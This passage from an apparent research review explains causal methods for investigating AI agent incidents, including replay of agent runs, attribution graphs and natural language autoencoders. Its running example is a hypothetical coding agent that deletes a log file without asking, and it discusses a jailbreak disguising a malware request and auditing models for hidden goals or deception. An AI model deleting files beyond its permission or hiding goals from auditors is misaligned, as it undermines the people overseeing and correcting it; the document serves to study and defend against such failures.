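4. Use only the reruns in which A is really gone, and validate the arrow if B disappears from enough of them.

One validated arrow goes from formatting errors to failures in handling context.

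Hou and colleagues give a language model the validated arrows and the strongest arrows from step 1 to detect errors in transcripts. They tested five open-weight models on one part of TRAIL, comparing this combined graph with the validated arrows alone and with 12 random arrows. Four of the five models got their best F1 score with the combined graph. But Hou and colleagues use only the validated arrows to explain failures and choose repairs.

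A can help predict B merely because difficult tasks cause both, so the better detection scores do not show that the arrows added from observation are causal.

To validate an arrow from A to B, Hou and colleagues take only runs in which B occurred, repair A, and count how often B is missing from the reruns. Unless the reruns are deterministic, B will sometimes disappear even if the repair does nothing. Suppose B occurs in 70% of continuations with or without A. It will then be missing from 30% of the repaired runs, and A will appear to have caused it in those cases. Their formula compares each repaired run with the original, so it cannot distinguish the repair's effect from chance. Rerunning the same steps without the repair would show how often B disappears by chance.

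They acknowledge that keeping the tool outputs fixed means the test measures only A's direct effect on the agent's later reasoning. If A is a badly worded search and the repair rewords it, the agent still receives the results of the bad search, so the test could miss most of the harm A does.

### A snapshot that left something out

A method that resumes an agent in a working environment also depends on restoring that environment correctly. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested whether identical snapshots of an agent's environment lead to identical continuations. They replaced the language model with a fixed program, so the only randomness came from tools that failed 5% or 20% of the time. They saved the environment at 24 points and restored each snapshot in a new process, using the same random seed as the live run. Hashes, which are short fingerprints of the data, confirmed that the restored snapshots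 were identical to the saved ones.

The restored runs nevertheless differed from the live run in 9 of 24 states at the lower failure rate and 20 of 24 at the higher one. Five restored copies of each state always agreed with one another, so an engineer who only compared copies would have concluded that the snapshots worked.

The snapshots did not record the environment's position in its sequence of random numbers. A seed determines this sequence, and the environment uses the numbers in order to decide whether each tool call fails. The live run had already used some of them by the time of the snapshot. The restored copies all resumed from the same wrong position, so their tool failures matched one another's but not the live run's. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved and restored the position too, all 24 states matched at both failure rates. Rebuilding each state by repeating the recorded steps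 from the start also worked.

The program retried each failed call until it succeeded, so the final grade was the same in every comparison, and comparing only the grades would have hidden the problem. A language-model agent might respond to a failed call by trying something riskier, but Pakhomov and Nijkamp did not measure whether these differences change how a real model behaves.

### Exact and distributional replay

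How much this matters depends on what the investigator wants to know. In exact replay, an unedited restored run continues identically to the original. In distributional replay, each possible continuation only has to be as likely as it was in the original. The restored runs in the test diverged from the live ones in 38% and 83% of states, close to the 45% and 84% expected from independent random draws. So they may have been good enough for estimating how often something happens after the restored point, even though they did not reproduce the original run.

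Distributional replay is enough to estimate how often an agent would delete the log with and without a note. Finding out whether this same run would have ended in a deletion without the note requires exact replay and a way to reuse the original random draws after the note is removed. Shah describes reusing the draws as hard once the two runs' texts have diverged.

Exact replay may be impossible with a model on another company's servers. Pakhomov and Nijkamp re-sent identical requests with the same seed to one such model, and none of the four calls they could compare returned the same text. All 34 calls matched on a system they controlled. Setting the temperature to 0 does not guarantee identical results either, because rounding can vary slightly with how the server groups requests.

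One proposal is for researchers to publish a "replay certificate", a measured rate of agreement between restored runs and a reference run with no edits. For exact replay, the reference should be the live run or a separate rebuild from the recorded steps, with the same randomness. For distributional replay, researchers would compare outcomes over many continuations and set the acceptable difference in advance. None of the replay methods reviewed for the proposal has a published certificate, including Causal Agent Replay, CausalFlow, DoVer, REFLECT and Who&When Pro.

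Liu and Li (2026), in *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories*, rank counterfactual replay as the strongest evidence of what a step contributed to an outcome. But they note that a text log cannot restore hidden state, undo irreversible actions or return outside services to their earlier state.

### Editing what the agent remembers

After restoring a state, an investigator can change the history the agent sees without changing the environment. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe four kinds of edit, shown here with the log-file agent.

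| Edit | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Healed history | Errors are corrected | The agent's earlier claim that nobody uses the log becomes a correct statement that the tests need it |
| Provenance swap | The same words come from a different source | The note about old logs appears in a user's message instead of a file |
| Placebo history | Harmless text of the same length replaces the record | Routine work replaces the discussion of logs |
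| Counterfactual injection | An error or outdated fact is added | The agent reads a false report that a backup exists |

The placebo is useful because a long history may affect an agent whatever it contains. Without it, an investigator who removes an error, and so shortens the record, cannot tell whether the error or the length mattered. The source of a statement can matter too. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe an experiment in which researchers moved wrong claims between a model's own thoughts and messages attributed to users, tools or memory, without changing the wording. The rate at which models explicitly corrected the claims rose by 23 to 93 percentage points.

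Editing an error out of the agent's history can mislead an investigator if the error has already changed the environment. Suppose the agent deleted a log file at step 10, and the investigator restarts the run from step 20 with a history in which the agent kept the file. The file is still missing, so the history no longer matches the environment. This mismatch wouldn't normally occur in the original run or in a run without the deletion. If the agent then searches other directories, the mismatch may be the reason.

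Such an edit estimates the direct effect of what the agent sees, given the environment as it is. It leaves out the harm an error does by changing the environment, which can be large. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite ChainSWE, a benchmark in which coding agents fix several bugs in the same repository. The agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when each attempt started from a repository with the earlier bugs correctly fixed, but only 36.5% when they inherited the results of earlier attempts. To measure the total effect of deleting the log, the investigator should go back to before step 10 and prevent the deletion, or both restore the file and correct the history.

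## How is a causal graph of a model's internal computation built and tested?

In a replay, an investigator changes what an agent reads or does. An investigator who has the model's weights can also change the computation between reading and acting, to look for causes there.

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token by a long list of numbers. It passes these lists through a stack of layers, and each layer adds its output to them. The two main parts of a layer are attention, which moves information from one token's position to another, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which processes the information at each position. The numbers the model computes along the way are its activations. At the end, it calculates a score, or logit, for every possible next token and converts the scores into probabilities.

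This calculation is already a structural causal model. An equation determines each activation, and for a fixed prompt the only noise before the model draws a token at random is from rounding. A researcher can therefore set an activation to any value and compute exactly what would have followed. But the graph has far too many variables for anyone to read, and most of them mean little to a person. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns of activation that often match one recognisable concept, such as Texas.

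### Replacing one internal value

Activation patching replaces an internal value of a model with its value from another input and measures the change in output. Suppose a coding agent reads a note saying that old logs can be deleted. A researcher runs the model again with a note saying that old logs must be kept, and records an activation, h, in both runs. She then repeats the first run but gives h its value from the second. If the model is now more likely to keep the logs, h is a mediator, meaning that it carries some of the note's influence on the output. The patch measures this indirect effect.

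Ablation instead removes a value, usually by setting it to zero or to its average over many inputs, and the choice between these can change the result. In this invented example, the score is the logit for deleting the log minus the logit for keeping it, so the model favours deletion when the score is positive. The score rises by one point for every one-point increase in h.

| Value of h | Source of the value | Score | Change |
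|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | The actual run | 2 | |
| 0 | Ablation to zero | −3 | −5 |
| 4 | Ablation to the average | 1 | −1 |
| 1 | Patch from the run with the other note | −2 | −4 |

Two of these replacements indicate that h caused the model to favour deletion by the "but for" test, but the third does not. Replacing h with its average compares this run with typical inputs, on which h is also high. Patching tests only the difference between the two notes and ignores whatever they share, such as the mention of old logs. Zero may be a value that h never takes in practice, so part of the five-point drop could come from putting the later layers in a state that never occurred in training. Anyone who reports that an activation was necessary should therefore state what replaced it. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which scores for proposed mechanisms changed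 a lot with seemingly insignificant details of the ablation.

Patching one part of the model can also miss a cause if another part is enough by itself to make the model delete the log, just as either of the two faults was enough to trigger the alert. Ameisen and colleagues often saw several mechanisms contribute in parallel, and argue that a mechanism can be important without being strictly necessary.

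### Building an attribution graph

A patch tests one suspected part of the model, and each test needs another run. It also doesn't show what that part represents. An attribution graph is meant to help with both problems. It shows which internal features contributed to which others, and to the output, on one input. Ameisen and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, build one as follows:

1. Train a transcoder, a network that learns to predict the outputs of the model's MLPs from their inputs. The training penalises wrong predictions and also penalises feature activity, so that only a few features are active at a time.
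2. Put the transcoder in place of the MLPs. The result is a replacement model, a more readable stand-in for the original.
3. Run the original model on the prompt in question and record how far the transcoder's predictions are from the true MLP outputs. Add these differences to the replacement model as fixed error terms.
4. Freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much each position draws on the others, at their values from this run. Do the same with the denominators that the model uses to normalise the scale of its activations.
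5. Calculate the edges between features, and the edges from the prompt's tokens and the error terms.
6. Prune the graph, keeping the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output and the edges that account for about 98% of what remains.

After step 4, features affect one another's inputs in a simple linear way:

```
edge from s to t = (activation of s) × (effective weight from s to t)
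input to t       = sum of all edges into t
```

The effective weight adds up the direct routes from s to t, including those through the frozen attention patterns. Routes through other features appear in the graph as paths with several edges.

Ameisen and colleagues use a "cross-layer" transcoder, in which a feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Their largest transcoder for a small 18-layer model has 10 million features, of which an average of 88 are active per token. With this transcoder in place, but without error terms, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on only half of the test prompts. (They left out prompts that the original model got wrong or found very easy.)

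The error terms make up whatever difference is left between the two models, so their outputs match exactly on the chosen prompt even if the transcoder is bad. The match is therefore not evidence that the models reach the output in the same way, and they may differ widely under other conditions. Testing whether the graph describes the original model requires changing a feature in that model and checking whether the predicted effects follow.

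### From Dallas to Austin

In a companion study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the Anthropic team asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model answered "Austin" without naming the state. It could have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it could have learned to associate Dallas directly with Austin.

The attribution graph contains a path from features for Dallas to features for Texas, and from there to features that promote the word "Austin". Another path leads from the word "capital" to features that promote the names of capitals, including "Austin". A direct edge also runs from Dallas to "Austin", which suggests that the model uses both the two-step route through Texas and the direct one.

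An edge measures how much its source contributes to a feature's input, which may not equal the effect of removing the source. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the Texas feature has an activation of 4 and an effective weight of 0.5 on the feature that promotes "Austin", giving an edge of 2. If the capital features add 1, the shortcut 0.3 and an error term 0.2, the total input is 3.5. Removing the Texas feature should lower the input to 1.5. But a transcoder feature is active only when its input exceeds a threshold. If the threshold is 1.8, the "Austin" feature switches off completely, although the Texas feature supplied only 57% of its input.

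To test the two-step route from Dallas to Texas to Austin, the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features taken from another prompt. The model then answered "Sacramento", the capital of California. It would not have given that answer if it had relied only on a memorised link between Dallas and Austin. This is good evidence that the state features can control the answer, but it doesn't measure how much the memorised link contributes in an ordinary run.

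Ameisen and colleagues ran similar tests on the 18-layer model, which answers "basketball" when given an unfinished sentence about the sport Michael Jordan plays. The graph has one path from the words about playing a sport and another from Jordan's name. Suppressing the features on either path had a large effect on the answer but a smaller effect on the features on the other path, as expected if the two paths run in parallel.

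A successful intervention can easily suggest too simple an explanation, as their addition example shows. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly adds 36 and 59 to get 95. When the researchers suppressed the features for the final digit 6, the model answered 98, as if it had replaced the 6 with a second 9 (9 + 9 = 18). If suppressing a digit simply replaced it with the other one, suppressing the 9 should give a number ending in 2, because 6 + 6 = 12, but the model answered 91. Both results still support the broader structure shown in the graph, in which the final digits follow a separate path from the rough size of the sum.

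These tests are fairly lenient. The researchers usually change several features at once, and reverse their activations instead of removing them. They typically try a range of layers and report the one with the largest effect. They also keep the attention patterns fixed during the intervention, so the test cannot detect effects that pass through changes in attention. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the graphs' predictions are much more detailed than such experiments can check.

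### What a graph leaves out

Because the attention patterns are frozen, a graph can show what information moved between positions but not why. Ameisen and colleagues describe a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt". The model predicts "Sally", and the graph traces this to the earlier "Sally". It leaves out the important step, in which attention picked out that word because it had followed "Aunt" before. When the model answers a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to option B, but not to the knowledge that 1945 is correct.

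For the log-file agent, a graph might trace a deletion to the note without showing why the model attended to the note rather than to an instruction to keep all logs. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) addresses this gap by explaining attention patterns through interactions between features and adding the results to attribution graphs.

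Error terms have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a path that reaches one stops there. In one of Ameisen and colleagues' examples, a user disguises a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capitals, and the model refuses. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words are error terms, so the graph cannot show how the model recognised the request. The researchers suggest that the transcoder does badly here because the text is so unusual. Investigators of flagged runs are likely to have this problem often, since unusual inputs are one thing that sets off monitors.

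A graph normally shows only active features, but a model may act as it did because a feature stayed inactive. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features, which are suppressed by features for familiar names. To explain why the model made up an answer, a researcher needs to know why the "can't answer" features were off. Ameisen and colleagues found these features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented person, Michael Batkin. Similarly, an agent might delete a file without asking permission because the features that would have made it ask stayed inactive, and a graph of that run alone would not show this.

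Each graph also covers one output on one prompt, and its features may not appear in the graph for another prompt. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during", and no feature was active on all twelve. The researchers therefore group related features by hand. They also label features by hand, usually after looking at texts that activate them, and can make mistakes even in arithmetic. They at first labeled a feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 as a feature for any sum ending in 5. A label such as "concealment" would be much harder to check, and a mistaken one could make an innocent action look deliberate.

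The team estimated in the companion study that its graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts it tried. Most of the published examples come from that quarter, so a reader who has seen only those will expect too much of the method.

An investigator also has to decide which output to trace. "Austin" is a single word, but an agent may plan a deletion over many pages and carry it out with an ordinary command. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) note that a hidden goal may never produce a single token that reveals it. They suggest tracing back from a pattern of activations that represents a broader action, such as refusing a request, but little published work does this. To explain an alert from a monitor that is itself a language model, an investigator could instead trace the word that gives the monitor's verdict.

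### Checking the edges against ablations

Case studies can show that some of a graph's predictions are right. To find out how often they are right, researchers compare many predicted effects with the results of ablations. To calculate one feature's influence on another, Ameisen and colleagues divided the absolute size of each edge by the total for all edges into the same node, multiplied these shares along each path between the two features, and added the results for all paths. They then ablated the first feature and measured the change in the second. The Spearman correlation between calculated influence and measured change was 0.72, where 1 would mean that both gave the same ranking. Influence also predicted effects on the model's output better than direct edges or the strength of a feature's activation did.

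The graphs are less reliable across many layers. Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes in the original model and in the replacement model with error terms. One layer later, the effects in the two models pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction), but the differences grew with each layer. A claim that one feature activates another a few layers later is therefore more reliable than an account that spans the whole model.

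In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) repeated the comparison on FLUX.1[schnell], an image generator that turns random noise into a picture in four steps and processes the prompt text and the image in two connected streams. For each of 86 graphs, they took the 30 features with the most influence on other features, removed each in turn from the original model, and measured how the other 29 changed.

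| | Graphs of image features (51) | Graphs of text features (35) |
|---|---|---|
| Average Spearman correlation | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| Range across graphs | 0.35 to 0.90 | 0.32 to 0.73 |
| Share of the target's input from features | 46% | 84% |
| Share from error terms | 30% | 4% |

(The remaining input comes from the prompt, the noisy image, and contributions that the method drops.) These correlations are high enough for the graphs to be useful in choosing what to test, but an individual edge can be badly wrong. Pairs of features with similar predicted influence sometimes had actual effects that differed tenfold or more. The comparison also uses only the size of each effect, so a graph could score well even if it is wrong about whether one feature excites or suppresses another. The 86 targets came from the paper's own case studies and, as Mazur and colleagues note, are not an independent sample.

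Their experiments on finished images test the graphs more directly. In the graphs, about 90% of the contributions in the first step come from the text stream, but only 5% in the last. Suppressing text features for a cat should therefore remove the cat only in the early steps. Doing so in the first two steps removed it from 26 of 36 images, and doing so in the last two removed it from none. In a control for a similar experiment on removing reflections, suppressing two features that the graph ranked as unimportant left all 85 images unchanged, so the effects of suppressing important features were not simply the result of disturbing the model.

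Mazur and colleagues also tested whether a graph is better than correlation for choosing which features to change. FLUX tends to draw stop signs red even when the prompt asks for white. On eight prompts like this, the researchers suppressed a feature for red together with three others. When they chose the three from the graph, the object had the requested colour in 82% of images. When they chose the three most often active at the same time as the red one, the figure was 77%, and chance could explain the difference. The graph's main advantage was fewer side effects, since the intervention destroyed the object in 14% of images with the graph's features and 22% with the others.

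### A claim about planning that could have failed

Even when interventions work, a researcher can overstate what the results show, particularly if she decides what they mean only after seeing them. Hanna and Ameisen define planning by two conditions, and an experiment can show that a model fails either one. The model must have an internal representation of a later word that causes it to write that word (forward planning) and also to write earlier words that prepare for the later one (backward planning).

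Finding the later word in a model's activations does not show that the model planned it. Researchers often look for the word with a probe, a simple classifier that learns to predict something from activations. A probe could probably predict the next numbers from the activations of a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, but such a model has no need to plan. A probe can also pick up information that the model never uses.

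Hanna and Ameisen studied five Qwen-3 models, with between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters. In one task, the model completes "Someone who handles financial records is". To write "an", it has to take account of the coming word "accountant". Only the largest model did this reliably. Attribution graphs showed features for "accountant" that activated features for "an", and the researchers tested them in three ways:

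- Setting the "accountant" features to zero made a correct "an" less likely. It hardly affected examples where the right word was "a", which the models choose by default.
- Multiplying the features by five made "an" more likely where a model had wrongly preferred "a". Multiplying randomly chosen features did not help.
- Changing the planning features while freezing all other features had much weaker effects, so much of their influence passes through intermediate features such as those for "an".

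On this task, the evidence supports a simple form of planning, one word ahead.

Rhyming couplets were a harder test. Earlier work found that Claude 3.5 Haiku chose "rabbit" as a rhyme in advance and wrote a line about hunger that led up to it. Hanna and Ameisen had the Qwen-3 models complete couplets and looked for features at the end of the first line that represented the rhyme. They then suppressed these features and strengthened those for a different rhyme. The largest model produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with a success rate of about 60% for ordinary rhymes, which is evidence of forward planning.

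The intervention also changed the words before the rhyme. To test whether the model had built the whole line around its last word, the researchers removed the last word from both the original line and the changed one, then had the model complete each while they steered it towards the new rhyme. The model produced the new rhyme about equally often from both lines. The changed words had therefore not prepared for the new rhyme any better than the original ones, so the second condition was mostly not met.

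Hanna and Ameisen chose the strength of the intervention by manual search, which may have helped the first condition succeed. The choice of strength is unlikely to explain why the second condition failed, since the same intervention was strong enough to change the rhyme. The larger models did show a slight trend towards backward planning, and some had features that prepared for short phrases such as "in the night". The earlier finding was about a different model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, so these results don't contradict it, but they give investigators a reason not to assume that two models produce similar text in the same way.

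## Can different internal explanations fit the same evidence?

The experiment that changed "Austin" to "Sacramento" ruled out the explanation that Claude 3.5 Haiku relied only on a memorised link. But after an experiment like this, several other explanations may still fit the evidence. Suppose two explanations of a deleted log pass every test. In one, the agent took the note as permission, and in the other, it merely reacted to the word "deleted". An engineer might fix these two problems in different ways, but she can't tell from the tests which one she has, just as an analyst can't tell two Markov equivalent graphs apart from observational data alone.

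### Searching a tiny network completely

Nobody can list every possible explanation of a language model, so Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to search exhaustively. One of them computes XOR, which takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Several algorithms can do this. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another checks separately for "only the first is 1" and "only the second is 1", and outputs 1 if either check succeeds.

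Researchers usually explain a network in one of two ways, and Méloux and colleagues tried both. The first is to find a circuit, a part of the network that reproduces its behaviour, and then work out what each neuron in it computes. The second is to start with an algorithm and look for a mapping from its variables to groups of neurons. In their study, a circuit had to give the right output for every input. An interpretation of a circuit had to assign each neuron a logical operation, such as AND or OR, that fitted its activations. A mapping had to correctly predict the effect of swapping the neurons' values.

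In the XOR network, 85 circuits passed perfectly. They averaged 535.8 valid interpretations each, or more than 45,000 in total. Starting from algorithms instead yielded 159 perfect mappings with no unnecessary neurons.

Some of these explanations may differ only in their labels. A neuron that is active unless both inputs are 0 computes OR if activity stands for 1, and the opposite of OR if activity stands for 0. But two different circuits differ in which neurons matter, so at most one of them can be the mechanism. XOR also has only four possible inputs, so there are few chances to rule out an explanation. Researchers can test a language model on far more inputs, but it also has far more parts, and Méloux and colleagues found that the number of explanations grew with the size of the network.

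### Matching an algorithm to a network

The mappings are an example of causal abstraction. A simple causal model is an abstraction of a network if intervening on the model has the same effect as the corresponding intervention on the network.

Suppose a network adds three numbers, and a researcher thinks it adds the first two, stores their sum S, and then adds the third. She finds some neurons that seem to hold S. She runs the network on 1, 2 and 3, but gives those neurons their values from a run on 4, 5 and 7. If she is right, S is now 9 and the network should answer 9 + 3 = 12. This swap is called an interchange intervention, and the share of swaps that give the predicted answer is the interchange intervention accuracy.

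The network may spread S over many neurons that also hold other information. The researcher then needs an alignment map, a function that translates activations into the algorithm's variables and back. Most researchers use linear maps, which can only form weighted sums, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require linearity. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map is unrestricted, any neural network can be mapped to any algorithm, under assumptions they consider reasonable.

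Roughly, this happens because a very flexible map can carry out the algorithm's computation itself. If the activations still contain all three numbers in some form, the map can add the first two to get S, even if the network never does. For a swap, the map can produce whatever activations make the network give the predicted answer. A perfect score then shows only how flexible the map is.

Linear maps prevent this, but they can miss information that a network stores non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to choose between a simple map that fits badly and a complex one that fits well. An investigator who reports an "intention to delete" inside an agent should therefore say what kind of map she used to find it.

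### Parts that take over

Removing part of a model can also mislead, because another part may take over. Suppose a model deletes a log when its score for doing so is positive. Part P adds 3 points and the rest of the model subtracts 1, so the score is 2 and the model deletes the log. A backup part, Q, adds nothing because P suppresses it. If a researcher removes P, Q becomes active and adds 2.5 points. The score falls only to 1.5 and the model still deletes the log, so P seems to matter little, although it supplied all of the support for the original deletion.

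Halpern's definition of an actual cause lets the researcher hold Q at zero, its value in the real run, which solves the problem as it did for the monitor with two checks. Removing P then lowers the score to −1 and stops the deletion, so P was a cause. However, she can do this only if she knows about Q. Joshi and colleagues cite two 2023 papers as evidence that other pathways in language models may be able to produce the same behaviour as the one a researcher has found.

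Patching can cause the opposite error by activating a pathway that the model was not using. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) describes a 2024 study by Makelov and colleagues that patched activations along a direction, meaning a fixed combination of neurons. Patching the direction that seemed to represent a feature changed the model's behaviour as expected, but activating a second direction, at right angles to the first, produced the same change. According to the blog post *Your Causal Variables Are Irreducibly Subjective*, other researchers replied that such results were artefacts of the experiments.

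The post also describes a well-known 2022 study that traced a model's stored facts to particular layers. Later researchers found that the tracing did not predict which layers were best to edit, and that edits at random locations could work just as well. So being able to change a behaviour from one place in a model is weak evidence that the model normally produces it there.

### What three experiments on refusal show

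Joshi and colleagues (ICML 2026) use the three levels of Pearl's hierarchy to describe how much such experiments establish. Their example is a model that refuses harmful requests unless a "jailbreak" prompt gets it to comply.

| Experiment | What it supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding: predict from a layer's activations whether the model will refuse | Refusal can be read from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
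| Steering: change the activations and count refusals | Changing this layer changes how often the model refuses on the tested prompts | This is the refusal mechanism, or it will work on new jailbreaks |
| Single-prompt counterfactual: find a change that would have made the model refuse one jailbreak | This change would have caused a refusal on this prompt | The same change would work on other prompts |

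Decoding can succeed because of a confounder. For example, an aggressive tone detected by an earlier layer might affect both the decoded activations and the refusal, even though those activations do not cause the refusal.

The single-prompt experiment comes closest to what an investigator of one incident wants. But a change that would have made the model refuse may not correct whatever went wrong, because a strong enough push towards refusing could make the model refuse almost anything.

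Joshi and colleagues want researchers to state three things with every causal claim: the estimand, the class of interventions, and the equivalence class, meaning the explanations that the evidence can't tell apart. Take the claim that an internal feature made an agent delete a log because it represented permission. The earlier patching example compared a note saying that old logs can be deleted with one saying that they must be kept. A full statement of the claim could be:

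- **Estimand:** the change in the probability of deletion on this prompt when the feature takes its value from the run with the other note.
- **Interventions:** swaps of this one feature between these two runs.
- **Equivalence class:** every explanation that predicts the same result for these swaps. One says that the feature represents permission, and another says that it responds to the word "deleted", which only the first note contains.

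Writing down the equivalence class suggests the next experiment. A note saying that old logs must not be deleted contains the word but gives no permission, so it can distinguish the two explanations. Joshi and colleagues compare this to having two iron filings that look and weigh the same, where only a magnet can show which one is magnetised.

The features may not be unique either. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. Many dictionaries can do this about equally well. For example, the numbers x and y contain the same information as x + y and x − y, so accuracy alone can't determine which pair to use. Preferring fewer active features narrows the choice but doesn't guarantee a single answer. Lin and Liu cite a 2025 experiment in which about a third of the features in a larger autoencoder were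 missing from a smaller one trained on the same data. The features in attribution graphs come from similar training, so graphs built with different replacement models might show different causes for the same deletion.

Joshi and colleagues also compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 papers with the evidence for them. About half the claims could be read as stronger than the evidence supported. This result depends on how the researchers classified verbs such as "encodes", and they attribute the gap to the field's unsettled terminology rather than to unreliable findings.

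### Does the explanation have to be unique?

Some researchers reply that it doesn't matter whether several explanations fit the same evidence. Méloux and colleagues note that, on a pragmatic view, an explanation may only need to let people predict and control a network. Joshi and colleagues discuss a 2025 proposal by Nanda and colleagues to judge interpretability by performance on practical tasks that stand in for an ultimate goal. Successes that support this view include using concepts extracted from a chess program to improve grandmasters' play and steering models to refuse requests.

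Joshi and colleagues answer that a method can work on the tasks it was tested on and fail on others. Edits to what a model knows sometimes stop working when a user rephrases the question, and probes can fail on new kinds of data. Success on a practical task therefore supports a broader claim only if we can rule out explanations under which the method would succeed on that task but fail at the real goal. An engineer can use the remaining explanations to predict how the method might fail.

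How precise an explanation must be depends on its purpose. Someone who only wants to classify activations can tolerate more ambiguity than someone who wants to edit a single fact. An engineer who wants to block a known jailbreak can test her fix directly and may never need to know the mechanism. An investigator who must explain why an agent deleted a log has no such test, because two explanations that predict equally well can still attribute the deletion to different causes.

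*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) partly avoids this problem by testing whether two models work in the same way without specifying how either works. The method makes variants of each model by changing parts that don't affect the behaviour, then compares the variants' internal representations. If the two models share an explanation, variants of one should be about as similar to the other model as to the model they came from.

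They first tried this on 600 small networks, built from six known algorithms for checking whether a list contains each of the numbers 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the algorithms sort the list and two count its elements. The average similarity score was 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms. They then tested language models on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", which should end with "Mary". Earlier research had found that GPT-2 and Pythia models reach this answer in different ways. The average score was 0.13 between the two families, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within them.

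A company could use such a test to check whether a new version of an agent still works like the version it investigated. But Sun and Toneva made the variants using circuits that other researchers had found, and those circuits may not be unique.

### People choose the variables

*Your Causal Variables Are Irreducibly Subjective* raises the more basic objection that someone has to choose a causal graph's variables before drawing it, and causal inference can't show whether the choice was right. Epidemiologists face the same problem when they ask whether obesity causes death, because the answer depends on how a person became obese and over what period. Similarly, a claim that part of a model "causes truthfulness" is unclear until someone says what counts as truthful.

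In the log-file example, R is 1 if the agent's reasoning proposes deleting the log. It is unclear whether "this log looks unnecessary" counts as a proposal. If one analyst counts it and another doesn't, they will estimate different effects from the same transcripts, even if neither makes a statistical mistake.

The post recommends describing each variable in ordinary language, having a language model label the data according to the description, and having people check the labels. Researchers would then publish the labelling procedure, which the post calls more important than the code. Someone who disagrees could examine a hundred examples and propose a better description. This would open the choice of variables to criticism, but people could still agree on a poor choice. For example, two analysts might label every transcript identically while both using a variable that combines two separate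 causes.

### Describing activations in English

With most of the methods described so far, a person has to decide what an internal state means. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced a way to generate a description of the state automatically. One copy of a language model, the verbaliser, turns an activation into a few short pieces of English text. Another copy, the reconstructor, reconstructs the activation from the text. The two are trained together to make the reconstruction as close as possible to the original. For three Claude models, the reconstructions captured about 60% to 80% of the variation in the original activations.

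Anthropic's announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), describes its method as turning Claude's thoughts into text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) objects that a description can identify an activation without correctly saying what it does. Suppose a verbaliser reads an activation from the log-file agent and writes "note about old logs; the agent has decided to delete them". The words about the note may be enough to recreate the activation. The claim about a decision is rewarded only if it brings the reconstruction closer to the original, and a false claim in similar words might bring it just as close.

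Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this in part by removing single claims about the input text from the descriptions. According to Šekrst and Geld, removing true claims harmed the reconstruction more than removing false ones did. But false claims related to the text helped more than unrelated false claims, as one would expect if the training rewards closeness rather than truth. Both trends were noisy, and the rate of invented details did not fall during training. The experiment did not cover claims about the model's own reasoning, which an investigator would most want to check.

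*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an experiment by Chalnev in which descriptions picked the right activation out of 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Simple linear probes were still better at classifying the same activations. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) audits descriptions using synthetic stories whose content the researchers know exactly, but its faithfulness measure does not cover whether a description matches what the model later computes.

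Interventions can provide some of the missing evidence. When Claude was about to write a rhyme, the verbaliser's text included "rabbit". The researchers changed this to "mouse", used the reconstructor to turn both texts into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. The model then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time, so this internal state affects the rhyme. In a similar test, changing "rewarded" to "penalised" in the description "even numbers are rewarded" also changed the model's choices. Šekrst and Geld accept that the state affects the choice, but point out that it could be a belief, a record of the instructions, or a tendency towards certain outputs.

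These descriptions can still be very useful for finding explanations to test. An automated auditor with access to them, but not to the training data, found the root cause of a flaw planted in a model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend treating the descriptions as hypotheses and looking for recurring themes. Šekrst and Geld reply that independent checks are hardest to find for hidden goals and deception, where people most want to use the method. They suggest reporting what identifies a state separately from what the state supposedly does, and marking the supposed effect as a hypothesis until an intervention has tested it.

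### Random networks, stated assumptions and valid intervals

A simple check is to apply the same method to a network with random weights. This network has learned nothing, so if the method finds an equally convincing explanation there, its success on the trained network is weak evidence for the explanation. Joshi and colleagues cite a 2025 study that found automatic scores for feature descriptions can be high even on random structure. A method that passes this check has found something about the trained model, but several explanations may still fit the same evidence.

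Researchers can also disagree because they measure different things. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues) describes two papers that reached conflicting conclusions about the same behaviour. A third study found that both were partly right but that inconsistent methods made their results impossible to compare.

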